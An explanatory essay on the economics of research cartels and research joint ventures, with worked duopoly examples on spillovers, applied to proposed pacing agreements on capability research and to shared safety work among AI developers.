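# Research joint ventures and research cartels as models for restraint among AI developers

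## Agreements on price, on research effort and on sharing results

Competing companies sometimes make agreements about research. They may fund a joint laboratory, share the results of their separate laboratories, or agree on how much each will spend. Economists treat these agreements differently from agreements on price because joint research can lead to better and cheaper products, but it can also lead to less innovation than the firms would have produced as rivals. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), a central reference, cites programs of its time that brought fierce competitors together, among them ESPRIT in Europe, the VLSI program in Japan and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States. In agreements of this type, companies share basic research but still compete in the market.

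Two proposed agreements among AI developers are to slow capability research (the work that makes AI systems more powerful) and to share safety work (the research, testing and security work meant to make those systems less likely to cause harm). The economics of research agreements may help predict the effects of each proposal, but its predictions differ by type of agreement.

### Price cartels and market competition

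A price cartel is an agreement between rivals to raise prices or cut output in the product market. Its effect depends on how the firms would otherwise compete, which economists mostly model in one of two ways. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the total quantity determines the price. In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and buyers choose between the sellers.

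For example, suppose that two firms make the same product at a cost of $40 per unit, and that the market price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units on sale. Under Cournot competition each firm makes 20 units, the price is $60, and each firm earns $400. At these quantities neither firm can earn more by changing its own output while its rival's output stays the same. Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium. Under Bertrand competition the outcome is harsher for the firms: each undercuts the other until the price falls to $40 and profit disappears. (Firms whose products differ can usually keep some margin, since a slightly lower price does not win over every buyer.)

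A price cartel in this market would hold total output to 30 units, or 15 per firm. The price would rise from $60 to $70, and each firm would earn $450. Buyers would pay more for a product that is no better, and some would stop buying it. Each firm would also have an incentive to break the agreement, because if the other kept to its 15 units, it could raise its own profit to about $506 by making 22.5.

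Even price cartels can arguably do some good. In *R&D Cooperatives and Market Collusion*, Hinloopen, Smrkolj and Wagener (2017) modeled firms that develop a technology over many years, and found that firms able to collude on price would develop some technologies that competing firms would abandon or never start. But collusion directly raises the price buyers pay, whether or not it leads to any research or discoveries.

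### Four ways to organize research

Agreements on research involve two separate decisions. Firms can choose their research effort alone or together, and they can keep their results private or share them. These choices give four possible arrangements.

| | Each firm chooses its own research effort | Firms choose their research effort together |
|---|---|---|
| **Each firm keeps its results private** | Independent research | Research cartel |
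| **Firms share their results** | Research joint venture with separate effort | Joint-venture cartel |

In a research cartel, which economists usually call an R&D cartel, rivals choose their research effort together to maximize their joint profit, without necessarily sharing results. In a research joint venture, rivals share results, whether or not they also decide together how much research to do. A joint-venture cartel does both. None of these requires the firms to agree on prices, and in most economic models the firms still compete for customers.

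The vocabulary largely follows Kamien, Muller and Zang's *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992). Yang's later *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D* analyzes all four combinations for two firms trying to improve their products' quality. Outside this literature, people often use "joint venture" for any cooperation on research, which blurs the difference between agreeing to share findings and agreeing on how much research to do.

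Private results rarely stay entirely private. Engineers change jobs, and rivals can often imitate an invention for less than it would cost them to make it themselves. A spillover is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches its rivals without payment. Economists write it as β (beta), which runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when rivals benefit as much as the firm that did the work. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a firm's cost per unit is

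A − x<sub>i</sub> − βx<sub>j</sub>

where A is the starting cost, x<sub>i</sub> is the firm's own research and x<sub>j</sub> is its rival's. If the rival's research lowers the rival's cost by $10 and β is 0.3, the firm's own cost falls by $3 although it did nothing. Yang treats full sharing in a joint venture as raising β to 1.

### Why the verdict depends on the case

The market from the price cartel example can also illustrate the effects of research agreements. Suppose each firm can carry out one research project, which costs $120 and lowers the firm's cost per unit by $6. If the firms share results, each project also lowers the rival's unit cost by $6, so two projects lower both firms' unit costs by $12. If they keep results private, each project lowers only the unit cost of the firm that carried it out. After the research, the firms compete in quantities. These numbers are invented,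 and a yes-or-no project is simpler than the sliding scale of research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, but the same economic forces apply.

In the first case, the firms research independently. If neither does the project, each earns $400. If only one does it, that firm earns $456 and its rival earns $324, because the cheaper producer takes sales from the other. Each firm therefore does the project whatever its rival does, and both earn $364, less than if neither had done any research. This is the racing equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own research effort alone. The joint optimum, the research efforts that maximize the firms' combined profit, is no research at all, and a research cartel would choose it. The firms gain from that agreement, but buyers lose because the price stays at $60 instead of falling to $56.

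Sharing results reverses the incentives. When a firm in a joint venture pays for a project, its rival gets the same cost reduction for free. If the firms choose their research effort separately, each does better to let the other pay, so neither does the research. Economists call this free riding. A joint-venture cartel avoids the problem and carries out both projects, because its members choose their effort together and count the benefit to both firms.

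| Arrangement | Firms that do the project | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | Both | $56 | $364 |
| Research cartel | Neither | $60 | $400 |
| Research joint venture with separate effort | Neither | $60 | $400 |
| Joint-venture cartel | Both | $52 | $456 |

This small example shows the same pattern as the more general result of Kamien and colleagues. They found that a joint venture whose members choose effort separately slows technological improvement and raises prices compared with independent research. A joint venture that also coordinates effort gave buyers and producers the highest combined benefit under Cournot competition, and in most cases under Bertrand competition.

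A research cartel does not always reduce research. In the example, if all findings leaked despite the firms' efforts to keep them private, separate firms would do no research, but a research cartel would carry out both projects. This is why d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that joint decisions raise research when spillovers are large and lower it when they are small. Knowing only that firms have agreed on their research budgets is therefore not enough to tell whether buyers should worry.

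The example assumed that the two projects lead to different discoveries. If they lead to the same one, the second laboratory is a waste, and two firms that share results can pay for one project, which gives both the lower cost and saves $120. *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures* (Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes duplicative research paths, where cooperating firms need only one laboratory, from complementary paths, where they keep two and coordinate what each one studies. According to *Research joint ventures*, by Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, firms short of money can also use a joint venture to drop duplicate projects and spend the savings on a wider variety of others.

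The kind of reward matters too. In the example, both firms can succeed and profit. Barba Navaretti and colleagues contrast such cases with tournaments, where there is only one way to obtain a technology and only one firm can hold the patent. In a winner-take-all race, which is a contest of this type, the first firm to succeed takes all or most of the reward, so firms care about succeeding before their rivals as well as about what they discover.

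Research agreements are harder to judge than price cartels because buyers usually see the benefit of research only later, when costs fall or products improve. A regulator therefore has to compare a future product with one that might otherwise have existed. Cooperation on research may also turn into cooperation on price. Hinloopen and colleagues cite the economist Frederic Scherer's remark that research cooperatives brought about the most egregious price-fixing schemes in American history. Competition law still allows some joint research, partly because firms that make research decisions together take account of how each firm's research benefits the others.

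### Where the two AI proposals belong

A pacing agreement is an agreement among AI developers to limit the speed of capability research. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes these agreements as coordinated commitments to slow capability development until safety research catches up. Leaders of several AI companies publicly supported the idea in September 2026. In the two-by-two table, a pacing agreement belongs with the research cartel because the developers would decide together how much capability research to do, or how fast to do it, and each could keep every finding to itself.

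A pacing agreement does not provide the shared findings or avoided duplication that usually justify a joint venture, though it may be tempting to call it one because joint ventures have a better reputation. Developers might have to show one another how much computing power they use, so that each could check that the others were keeping their word, but that is different from sharing results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction between monitoring how developers use their computing power and publishing what they discover.

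A pacing agreement closely resembles a research cartel, but the two differ in how they set research effort. In the economic models, a research cartel chooses the most profitable level of effort, which may mean more research than before. A pacing agreement commits developers in advance to slowing down, and its supporters justify it by safety. If it would also raise the developers' profits, there is more reason to be suspicious of their motives.

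A pacing agreement also differs from a price cartel, although Holland & Knight warn that critics can characterize it as an agreement to restrict output. Slower research does not necessarily reduce the AI services available today. In Gan's model, developers divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. With the safety share held at 5 percent, a developer that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power has 70 percent left for customers, up from 45. Customers would, however, wait longer for better AI models. An agreement on research speed also would not prevent the same companies from agreeing on prices.

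Sharing safety work belongs in the other row of the table. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it is working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on AI safety. If developers exchange safety findings while each decides how much safety work to do, they have a research joint venture with separate effort. If they also agree on how much each will do, they have a joint-venture cartel confined to safety. The same companies could run a research cartel in capability research and a joint venture in safety work at the same time, so it makes little sense to judge cooperation between AI labs as a whole.

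The free riding in the worked example could also occur in shared safety work, because a developer might leave the expensive testing to others. Developers would be tempted to save money, but they would probably have less reason to hold back than the firms in the example. Those firms hold back partly because their research would make a competitor stronger. A developer that helps a rival avoid a catastrophe may also be protecting itself, if the catastrophe would hurt everyone.

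### When research itself is dangerous

Most of this literature counts more research as a gain. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin measure public benefit as the gains to buyers and producers minus the cost of research. In their model, research lowers production costs and costs money, and it has no other effect on anyone. The best amount of research by this measure is higher than what firms choose under any arrangement in the paper, so an agreement that reduces research looks harmful almost by construction.

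That assumption is reasonable for cheaper manufacturing but much less safe for technology that could cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the classic models of research races leave out any disaster risk common to all the firms. Economists model such a risk with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a small hazard adds up over time. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month amounts to a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

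In the worked example, a risk of that size would make the research cartel better for the public than independent research. Without any danger, independent research is better, because buyers and firms together gain $1,696, against $1,600 when the cartel blocks both projects. (The buyers' gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.) But if the research also had more than about a 5 percent chance of destroying the whole market, after the firms had spent their money but before anyone benefited, the public would do better under the cartel. The threshold would be lower if the disaster also harmed people outside the market.

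A slowdown is not always desirable. The joint optimum is the best outcome for the firms, and Gan points out that it leaves out benefits to consumers and any losses to people other than the developers. Firms acting together could therefore slow down too little or too much. Delay can also add to the danger if it prolongs exposure to a risky technology that already exists. In Gan's model, slowing down benefits developers only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. When he removes that learning from his main scenario, developers have no reason to slow down, whether they compete or follow a common rule.

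## Models of research that leaks to rivals

A research cartel can slow research down or speed it up, depending on how much of each firm's research leaks to its rival. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin derived this result in 1988 from a model of a market with two firms.

### How the firms choose research and output

The two firms sell an identical product. Its price is a − bQ, where Q is the total number of units for sale, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Each firm's unit cost is, as before, A − x<sub>i</sub> − βx<sub>j</sub>, where x<sub>i</sub> is its own research and x<sub>j</sub> its rival's. Research costs a firm γx<sub>i</sub>²/2, so doubling it quadruples the cost, which reflects diminishing returns.

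The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Economists solve such a model backward, starting with output, because a firm deciding on research has to anticipate the output choices that will follow.

In the output stage, each firm adds units until one more would bring in less revenue than it costs. If c<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>j</sub> are the two unit costs after research, firm i ends up producing

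q<sub>i</sub> = (a − 2c<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub>) / 3b

A firm's own cost therefore affects its output twice as strongly as its rival's cost does. Substituting the cost formula gives

q<sub>i</sub> = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x<sub>i</sub> + (2β − 1)x<sub>j</sub>] / 3b

The margin on each unit is bq<sub>i</sub>, so the firm's profit is bq<sub>i</sub>² minus the cost of its research.

In the research stage, one more unit of effort raises the firm's profit from sales by 2(2 − β)q<sub>i</sub>/3. An independent firm keeps going until this gain equals the cost of the next unit of research, γx<sub>i</sub>. When both firms do this, each arrives at the racing effort:

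x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

A research cartel also counts what each firm's research does to the other firm's output, which is the term 2β − 1. Adding that to 2 − β gives 1 + β, and the joint effort is

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

### Why the two efforts cross at one half

The formulas give the same answer at β = 0.5, where 1 + β equals 2 − β. Research by a firm's rival lowers the rival's cost, which makes it a tougher competitor, but leakage also lowers the firm's own cost. A firm's own cost counts twice as much as its rival's, so the two effects cancel when β is 0.5. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000), in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*, show that when a rival does more research, a firm sells less if β is below 0.5 and more if β is above it.

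When the spillover is below one half, a firm's research mainly hurts its rival. Independent firms ignore that harm and do more research than is good for their combined profit, so a cartel cuts back. Above one half, research mainly helps the rival, and a cartel does more of it than independent firms, which ignore that benefit.

The same threshold governs how a firm responds when its rival slows down alone. If findings leak little, the firm gains more from its own research when its rival cuts back, so it does more and offsets part of the cut. If findings leak a lot, it cuts back too. When research is cheap and leakage is low, these responses can become so strong that firms never settle into the racing equilibrium. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009), a survey of partial agreements between competitors, credits this point to the economist Irene Henriques and gives a β of 0.17 as the level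 at which this is a risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. Nobody would pay more than $20 for the product, each unit costs $10 to make before any research, and one unit of research lowers the firm's unit cost by $1. The table compares independent research with a research cartel whose members still compete on output and with a cartel that controls both research and output. The last column adds the buyers' gain to the profits of both firms.

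| Leakage and arrangement | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain plus profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2, independent research | 2.63 | $11.23 | $12.31 | $63.1 |
| β = 0.2, research cartel | 1.59 | $12.06 | $13.23 | $57.9 |
| β = 0.2, cartel on research and output | 1.83 | $13.90 | $15.24 | $49.1 |
| β = 0.8, independent research | 1.75 | $11.23 | $16.16 | $70.8 |
| β = 0.8, research cartel | 3.13 | $9.58 | $17.36 | $89.0 |
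| β = 0.8, cartel on research and output | 3.78 | $11.60 | $21.01 | $77.3 |

When a fifth of the benefit of research leaks to rivals, the research cartel cuts each firm's effort by about 40 percent, from 2.63 to 1.59, and buyers pay more. When four fifths leaks, the cartel raises effort from 1.75 to 3.13, and buyers pay less. The firms profit from the agreement in both cases, so their willingness to sign it is not evidence of whether it will speed up research or slow it down.

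A firm can gain by breaking either agreement. At β = 0.2, a firm whose partner keeps to 1.59 does best by secretly raising its own effort to 2.83, which increases its profit from $13.23 to $14.21 and reduces its partner's to $11.32. At β = 0.8, a firm gains by cutting its effort to 1.88 and relying on its partner's findings. Firms therefore need a way to detect extra research under an agreement to slow down, and shirking under an agreement to speed up.

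### Which arrangement is best for the public

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin rank the arrangements by how close each comes to the research and output that would give buyers and firms the highest combined benefit. When β is above 0.5, the cartel on research and output comes closest on research, because firms that control the price keep more of what their research earns. But that cartel also restricts output, and the research cartel comes closest on output. When β is 0.4 or less, independent firms come closest on both.

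When it first appeared, the paper wrongly ranked the cartel on research and output above independent firms in research at low leakage, because an inequality was reversed. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin published an erratum in 1990 showing that such a cartel does more research than independent firms only if β is above 0.41. In the example, at β = 0.2, the cartel does 1.83 units of research per firm and independent firms do 2.63, which is consistent with the correction. The error did not affect the threshold of one half for a research cartel.

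The firms' interests and the public's therefore conflict when leakage is low, because the research cartel earns more and the public gets less. Lambertini and Rossini (2004), in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers*, tested whether this result depends on how research is modeled. In their model, each unit of research costs a fixed amount, and production costs approach zero without reaching it as firms do more research. The public still does better under the research cartel only when β is above 0.5, while the firms also prefer it when β is below 0.5.

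All of these rankings assume that research harms nobody outside the market. Suppose instead that each unit of research does a fixed amount of damage to people who neither make nor buy the product. At β = 0.2, the research cartel does about 2.09 fewer units of research in total than independent firms, and buyers and firms together lose about $5.15. Dividing the loss by the reduction shows that the research cartel is better for the public if each unit does more than about $2.50 of damage. That threshold is a little under half of what the last unit of research costs an independent firm, so the damage does not have to be enormous to reverse the ranking.

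A research cartel is still a poor tool for controlling such harm, because its members do the same amount of research however large the harm is, unless it also threatens the firms themselves. In the example, 1.59 units per firm would be the right amount only if each unit did about $3.2 of harm. Above about $5.3, the public would be best off with no research, but the cartel would still do the same amount. With high leakage, the cartel adds to the harm because it increases research. At β = 0.8, the public would be better off with independent firms once the harm exceeded about $6.6 per unit.

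### More firms, different products and price competition

The threshold of one half applies to a market where two firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, analyzed markets where any number of firms sell products that differ to some degree. He measures similarity with a number θ (theta), which is 0 when the products do not compete at all and 1 when they are identical.

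If the firms compete in quantities, the threshold is θ/2, however many firms there are. If they compete on price, it is higher and rises with the number of firms. For two firms it is θ/(2 − θ²). His formulas give these values of β, above which an agreement among all the firms in the market would increase research:

| Similarity of products (θ) | Quantity competition, any number of firms | Price competition, two firms | Price competition, five firms |
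|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Almost 1 | 0.50 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

Firms with very different products take few customers from each other, so a firm gains from a rival's research even if only a little of it leaks. Under price competition, more has to leak before the firm gains, because more of each cost reduction is passed on to buyers. When firms with nearly identical products compete on price, a research cartel will cut research unless almost everything leaks.

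This matters for AI because the largest developers sell services that many customers can swap for one another, and they compete at least partly on price. By Hinloopen's figures, five such firms with a product similarity of 0.8 would profit from a joint slowdown even if 60 percent of the benefit of their research leaked. But nobody has measured θ for AI models. Developers also compete on quality and on who releases first, and these models leave out both.

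Hinloopen's welfare result is close to the original one. Under price competition, a research cartel raises the combined gain of buyers and firms exactly when it raises research. The same is true under quantity competition with two firms. With three or more, it is true if β is above one twelfth, but below that it depends on the details of the market.

### Agreeing on one thing and competing on another

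A research cartel whose members still compete for customers is a case of semi-collusion, in which firms agree on one variable and compete on another. Semi-collusion can backfire because an agreement that makes each sale more profitable gives members more reason to compete for sales in any way the agreement does not cover.

Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, modeled firms that build production capacity as rivals and then set the price together, with each firm's share of sales depending on its share of capacity. For example, suppose there are two firms, buyers want 100 units at a price of zero and one unit fewer for every cent added to the price, and capacity costs 10 cents per unit. Firms that compete throughout would each build 30 units, charge 40 cents and earn $9. If they expect to set the price together, each builds 62.5 units to claim a larger share of sales,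 but sells only 25 at the agreed price of 50 cents. The cost of the idle capacity cuts each firm's profit to $6.25, so the agreement hurts the firms as well as the buyers, who pay a higher price.

Germany's coal cartel of the 1920s followed a similar course. According to a 1932 account cited by Steen and Sørgard, the cartel set each member's output as a percentage of its capacity. The members expanded their capacity until it was about 25 percent above the highest production of the boom years.

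In another version of Fershtman and Gandal's model, firms compete in research instead of capacity and then agree on output. They do more research than they would without the agreement, and if research is cheap, they do so much that they earn lower profits. Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion*, let research leak to rivals in a model of this type and found that firms and consumers could both gain from the agreement or both lose.

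This does not happen to the research cartel in the 1988 model because its members agree on research first and compete on output afterward. They cannot lose by agreeing, since they could always settle on the amounts of research they would have chosen separately. A pacing agreement among AI developers would have the same protection only if developers made the decisions it doesn't cover afterward. Decisions about computing power would probably come earlier, because developers have to order chips and build data centers well before they use them. If an agreement allotted capability research in proportion to each developer's computing power, developers would have a reason to add more, much as the coal companies had a reason to expand their mines. Equal allowances, or limits based on past figures, would avoid that incentive.

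Restraint in one area also frees resources for another. In Gan's model, computing power shifts from capability research to customers, which may be harmless or even welcome. A shift would be less welcome if developers responded to an agreement limiting only the largest training runs by moving their researchers and chips to other ways to make models more capable.

### How fast capability findings spread among AI developers

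Applied to AI, the model implies that developers seeking to maximize joint profit would slow capability research only if leakage of findings is below a threshold that depends on how they compete. No study has estimated β for AI developers. The available evidence covers narrower questions, such as how easily ideas escape, how far followers lag behind leaders and how much of AI progress comes from ideas.

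Ideas are hard to keep inside a company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares algorithmic insights, meaning better methods for building and training AI models, with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its insights exist in code, documents and people's memories, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. These insights are valuable, and the report equates the improvement in methods with a roughly threefold gain in effective computing power every year.

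Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, estimate how much outsiders miss. Buck, who works on AI safety outside the companies, guesses that he would learn about as much from a job at a leading developer as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate is one well-connected person's judgment, and it covers information useful for safety, not everything a competitor would want. The post also names secrets that lasted longer. OpenAI kept the work behind o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Those rivals had found the result on their own, which outsiders can mistake for a leak.

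The gap between leaders and followers gives another rough indication. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT quoted in Fast Company Middle East, cites research by Epoch AI and puts the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, three to six months behind the best closed ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a similar lag of six months for a country that follows the leader, but does not measure it.

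Converting a lag in months into a spillover requires an assumption about how long a finding stays valuable. Suppose that rivals cannot use a finding for the first three to six months and can use it fully after that. If the finding is valuable for a year, they get between half and three quarters of its benefit, so β would lie between 0.5 and 0.75. If it is obsolete after six months, β would lie between 0 and 0.5. The same lag can therefore put β on either side of the threshold, and a faster pace of research lowers β.

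This calculation probably overstates leakage because followers also make progress on their own. Leakage can occur through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers keep up with American ones, but that several other factors matter at least as much. She named hacking, insiders and the Chinese developers' own innovations, the last of which are not leakage.

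Convergence between models doesn't prove leakage either. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the capabilities where they are behind. Leaked findings would explain that pattern, but so would diminishing returns, since a weak model has more easy improvements left. After controlling for the quality of a developer's previous model, the study found no evidence that its next model is stronger where its rivals are stronger. This result doesn't support the idea that one developer's advance quickly improves its rivals' models, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

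The strongest evidence that some capability gains leak little to rivals concerns computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of computing power, progress shared across the field, advantages specific to one developer and differences between individual models. By the end of the period, shared progress let developers match earlier results with about one seventh of the computing power. But the computing power used to train the top models grew about 5,000-fold, and it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a larger training run lowers the cost of a rival's run only through what the rival can learn from the finished model.

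Ideas mattered more at lower levels of performance. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell about 50-fold, with shared progress and developers' own techniques contributing equally. The study covers only two benchmarks in detail and stops in early 2025, so the balance may have changed since. It also counts simultaneous improvements across the field as shared progress, whether they leaked or several developers found them independently.

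On this evidence, larger training runs probably fall below the threshold, so developers acting together would profit from holding them back. General methods that spread through conversations, publications and departing employees may lie above it, so developers acting together would profit from doing more research on them. This fits the 1990 erratum, in which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect generic research to leak more than work on specific applications. A pacing agreement that limited training runs would then be closer to the developers' financial interest than one that limited all capability research.

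Leakage can also change, partly because of the agreement itself. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect members of a research agreement to leak more to each other than to outsiders. If developers had to show one another their work to prove they were keeping to a slower pace, they might increase leakage (β) and weaken their own financial reason for slowing down. Checks that revealed only how much computing power each developer was using would carry less of that risk.

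However, developers could become more secretive. Buck and Anders expect competition to keep release delays short for now, but they think a developer whose AI systems were speeding up its own research might pull ahead and keep its best models and methods private. β would then fall, making a joint slowdown more profitable for the group. But each developer would also gain more from breaking the agreement, and its rivals would find the extra research harder to detect.

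## Models of pooled research results

Firms that pool their results deliberately share all of their research with each other. In the duopoly example above, pooling raises β from 0.2 to 1. If the firms still choose their research levels separately, each does 1.43 units of research, down from 2.63 without pooling. If they choose them together, each does 4.0 units.

Each firm now benefits from two laboratories, so progress falls by less than research does. Firms that pool results but choose effort separately still cut their unit costs by less than independent firms do, $2.86 compared with $3.16, and the price is $11.43 instead of $11.23. If they also choose effort jointly, unit costs fall by $8 and the price is $8.

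Kamien and colleagues also found that firms do less research when they pool results but choose their effort separately. They do less partly because each can free ride on the others' work, and partly because a firm gains fewer customers from findings it shares. Under quantity competition, a firm that cuts its own unit cost by a dollar gains twice as many sales as it would if its rival's cost also fell by a dollar.

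### Two ways to model leakage

The 1988 and 1992 papers differ in what leaks between firms. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each firm's research spending lowers its costs with diminishing returns, and part of that cost reduction leaks to its rival. In Kamien and colleagues' model, the spending itself leaks, so a firm benefits as if it had spent its own budget plus a fraction β of its rival's, and diminishing returns apply to that total.

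The difference matters most when firms share everything. In the example, a laboratory that spends $4 lowers unit costs by $2. Two laboratories that spend $2 each and share their results lower unit costs by $2.83 under the 1988 assumptions and by $2, the same as the single laboratory, under the 1992 assumptions. The table applies both versions to the same market.

| Arrangement | Fall in unit cost (1988 version) | Price (1988 version) | Fall in unit cost (1992 version) | Price (1992 version) |
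|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research, β = 0.2 | $3.16 | $11.23 | $2.50 | $11.67 |
| Research cartel, β = 0.2 | $1.90 | $12.06 | $1.54 | $12.31 |
| Research joint venture with separate effort | $2.86 | $11.43 | $1.25 | $12.50 |
| Joint-venture cartel | $8.00 | $8.00 | $2.86 | $11.43 |

The joint-venture cartel performs best in both versions, but by a much smaller margin in the 1992 version. The two versions also differ on whether a research cartel or a joint venture with separate effort is worse for buyers. Amir (2000) compared the models in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* and found that they conflict on several key conclusions. He doubts that the 1988 model is valid when leakage is high, because it then gives the firms' combined research increasing returns. That assumption may suit laboratories that study different questions, because their findings add up.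 The 1992 version better fits laboratories pursuing the same line of research.

In both versions, firms that share results but set their research effort separately earn more than firms that work independently, because they spend less on research. Their buyers pay more, so buyers have reason to care whether a joint venture also sets its members' effort.

### When two ventures do better than one

Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, showed that splitting an industry into competing ventures sometimes leads to lower prices than putting every firm into one joint-venture cartel, and that in those cases exactly two ventures are best. So even if a single cartel is the best arrangement for two firms, it is not always best for a whole industry.

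An example with four firms shows why. Suppose demand and starting costs are the same as before, research is twice as expensive, and firms share within a venture as in the 1992 model. If nothing leaks between ventures, the results are:

| Organization of the four firms | Fall in unit cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One venture of four | $0.87 | $11.30 |
| Two ventures of two | $1.36 | $10.91 |
| Four separate laboratories | $0.87 | $11.30 |

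A venture that includes every firm has no rival to take sales from. A firm on its own has rivals, but its research benefits only itself. Each of the two competing ventures can take sales from the other, and its research benefits both of its members. But if more than half of each venture's research leaks to the other, the single venture leads to lower prices.

The firms would not choose to split up, because each earns $4.35 in the single venture and $3.31 in one of the two competing ventures. Competition between ventures helps buyers in this example, but it slightly lowers the combined gain of buyers and firms, from $55.2 to $54.5, because the two ventures pay for the same discoveries twice.

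### Why large firms may exclude small ones

These examples assume that all firms are the same size. *Strategic Choice of Partners* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2000) extends the 1992 model to two firms with different costs. The firm with lower costs sells more, so it gains more from each cost reduction and does more research. Its lead grows unless a joint venture gives both firms the same cost reduction. The joint venture therefore helps the smaller firm and hurts the larger one.

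The small firm could offer to pay for more of the research, but that may not be enough to make joining worthwhile for the large firm. Suppose the firms start with unit costs of $8 and $12, and research costs the same as in the four-firm example. Working separately, the large firm earns $35.4 and the small one $0.4. In a joint-venture cartel, the large firm would earn only $33.1 even if the small firm paid for all the research. With starting costs of $9 and $11, the two could reach a deal that benefits both.

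Exclusion doesn't always raise prices. In the example with the larger gap, buyers pay $12.50 whether or not the firms cooperate, because the large firm's additional research makes up for the small firm's lack of research. But when excluded, the small firm sells less than half of what it would in a joint venture and is more likely to leave the market.

Röller and colleagues also looked for this pattern in American data. Under a 1984 law, firms could reduce their exposure to antitrust damages by registering their joint ventures. Of 20,942 pairs of firms, 502 belonged to the same venture. Röller and colleagues found that firms were less likely to join together the more they differed in size. The theory predicts this, but another possible explanation is that firms of similar size have more to offer each other. In 1985 the US Department of Justice worried about the opposite problem, that a venture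 might include so many firms that too few remained outside to compete with it in research.

### Soft competition and tight budgets

In the models so far, more spending always means more progress. Brunner and colleagues instead let firms choose among many possible projects, only one of which will succeed. Two independent firms both try the cheapest projects, while a joint venture pays for each project once.

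Whether the venture also tries more projects depends on how much a firm gains from being the only one to succeed. Suppose each firm earns $10 million with the old technology and $14 million if both have the new one. If a sole innovator would earn $16 million, an independent firm would pay up to $6 million for a project that its rival ignores. A joint venture would pay up to $8 million, because each member gains $4 million. Brunner and colleagues call this case soft competition. Here a joint venture makes success more likely even if no results would leak between independent firms.

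If a sole innovator would earn $20 million, an independent firm would pay up to $10 million for a project. The joint venture would normally try fewer projects than the two firms would separately, but expensive credit can reverse this. At an interest rate of 30 percent, a firm that has to borrow would pay only about $7.7 million for a project, while a joint venture that saves enough on duplicate projects to avoid borrowing would still pay up to $8 million. The joint venture would then be more likely to succeed than the independent firms without spending more, so a fall in research spending does not prove that a joint venture has slowed innovation.

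These results agree in part with *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz 1986), which found that industrywide sharing tends to help the public when firms compete little in the product market and when research would leak anyway. But Brunner and colleagues also found that firms sometimes profit from joint ventures that reduce innovation, because the savings alone can make the ventures worthwhile.

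### Why members hold back knowledge

The 1992 model assumes that members of a joint venture share everything. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) instead lets members decide how much to share, but whatever they share becomes more likely to leak to outsiders. If sharing itself costs nothing, members generally share everything when these leaks are small and nothing when they are large. They are more willing to share in a venture that covers most of the industry, because fewer outsiders can benefit.

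*Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates*, by Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders, found that research cartels able to set their own level of sharing would almost always choose either the minimum or the maximum, and that the minimum can be the most profitable. Firms that coordinate their research budgets may therefore not want to pool their findings at all.

Even when the members as a group want to share, each has a reason to cheat, because it receives the others' findings whatever it contributes and its own best idea is worth more if its rivals don't have it. Atallah cites research in which firms hesitated to send their best researchers to a joint venture and shared less about devices that were close to being sold. Members of Japanese ventures usually kept separate laboratories, which made it harder to know what each had discovered.

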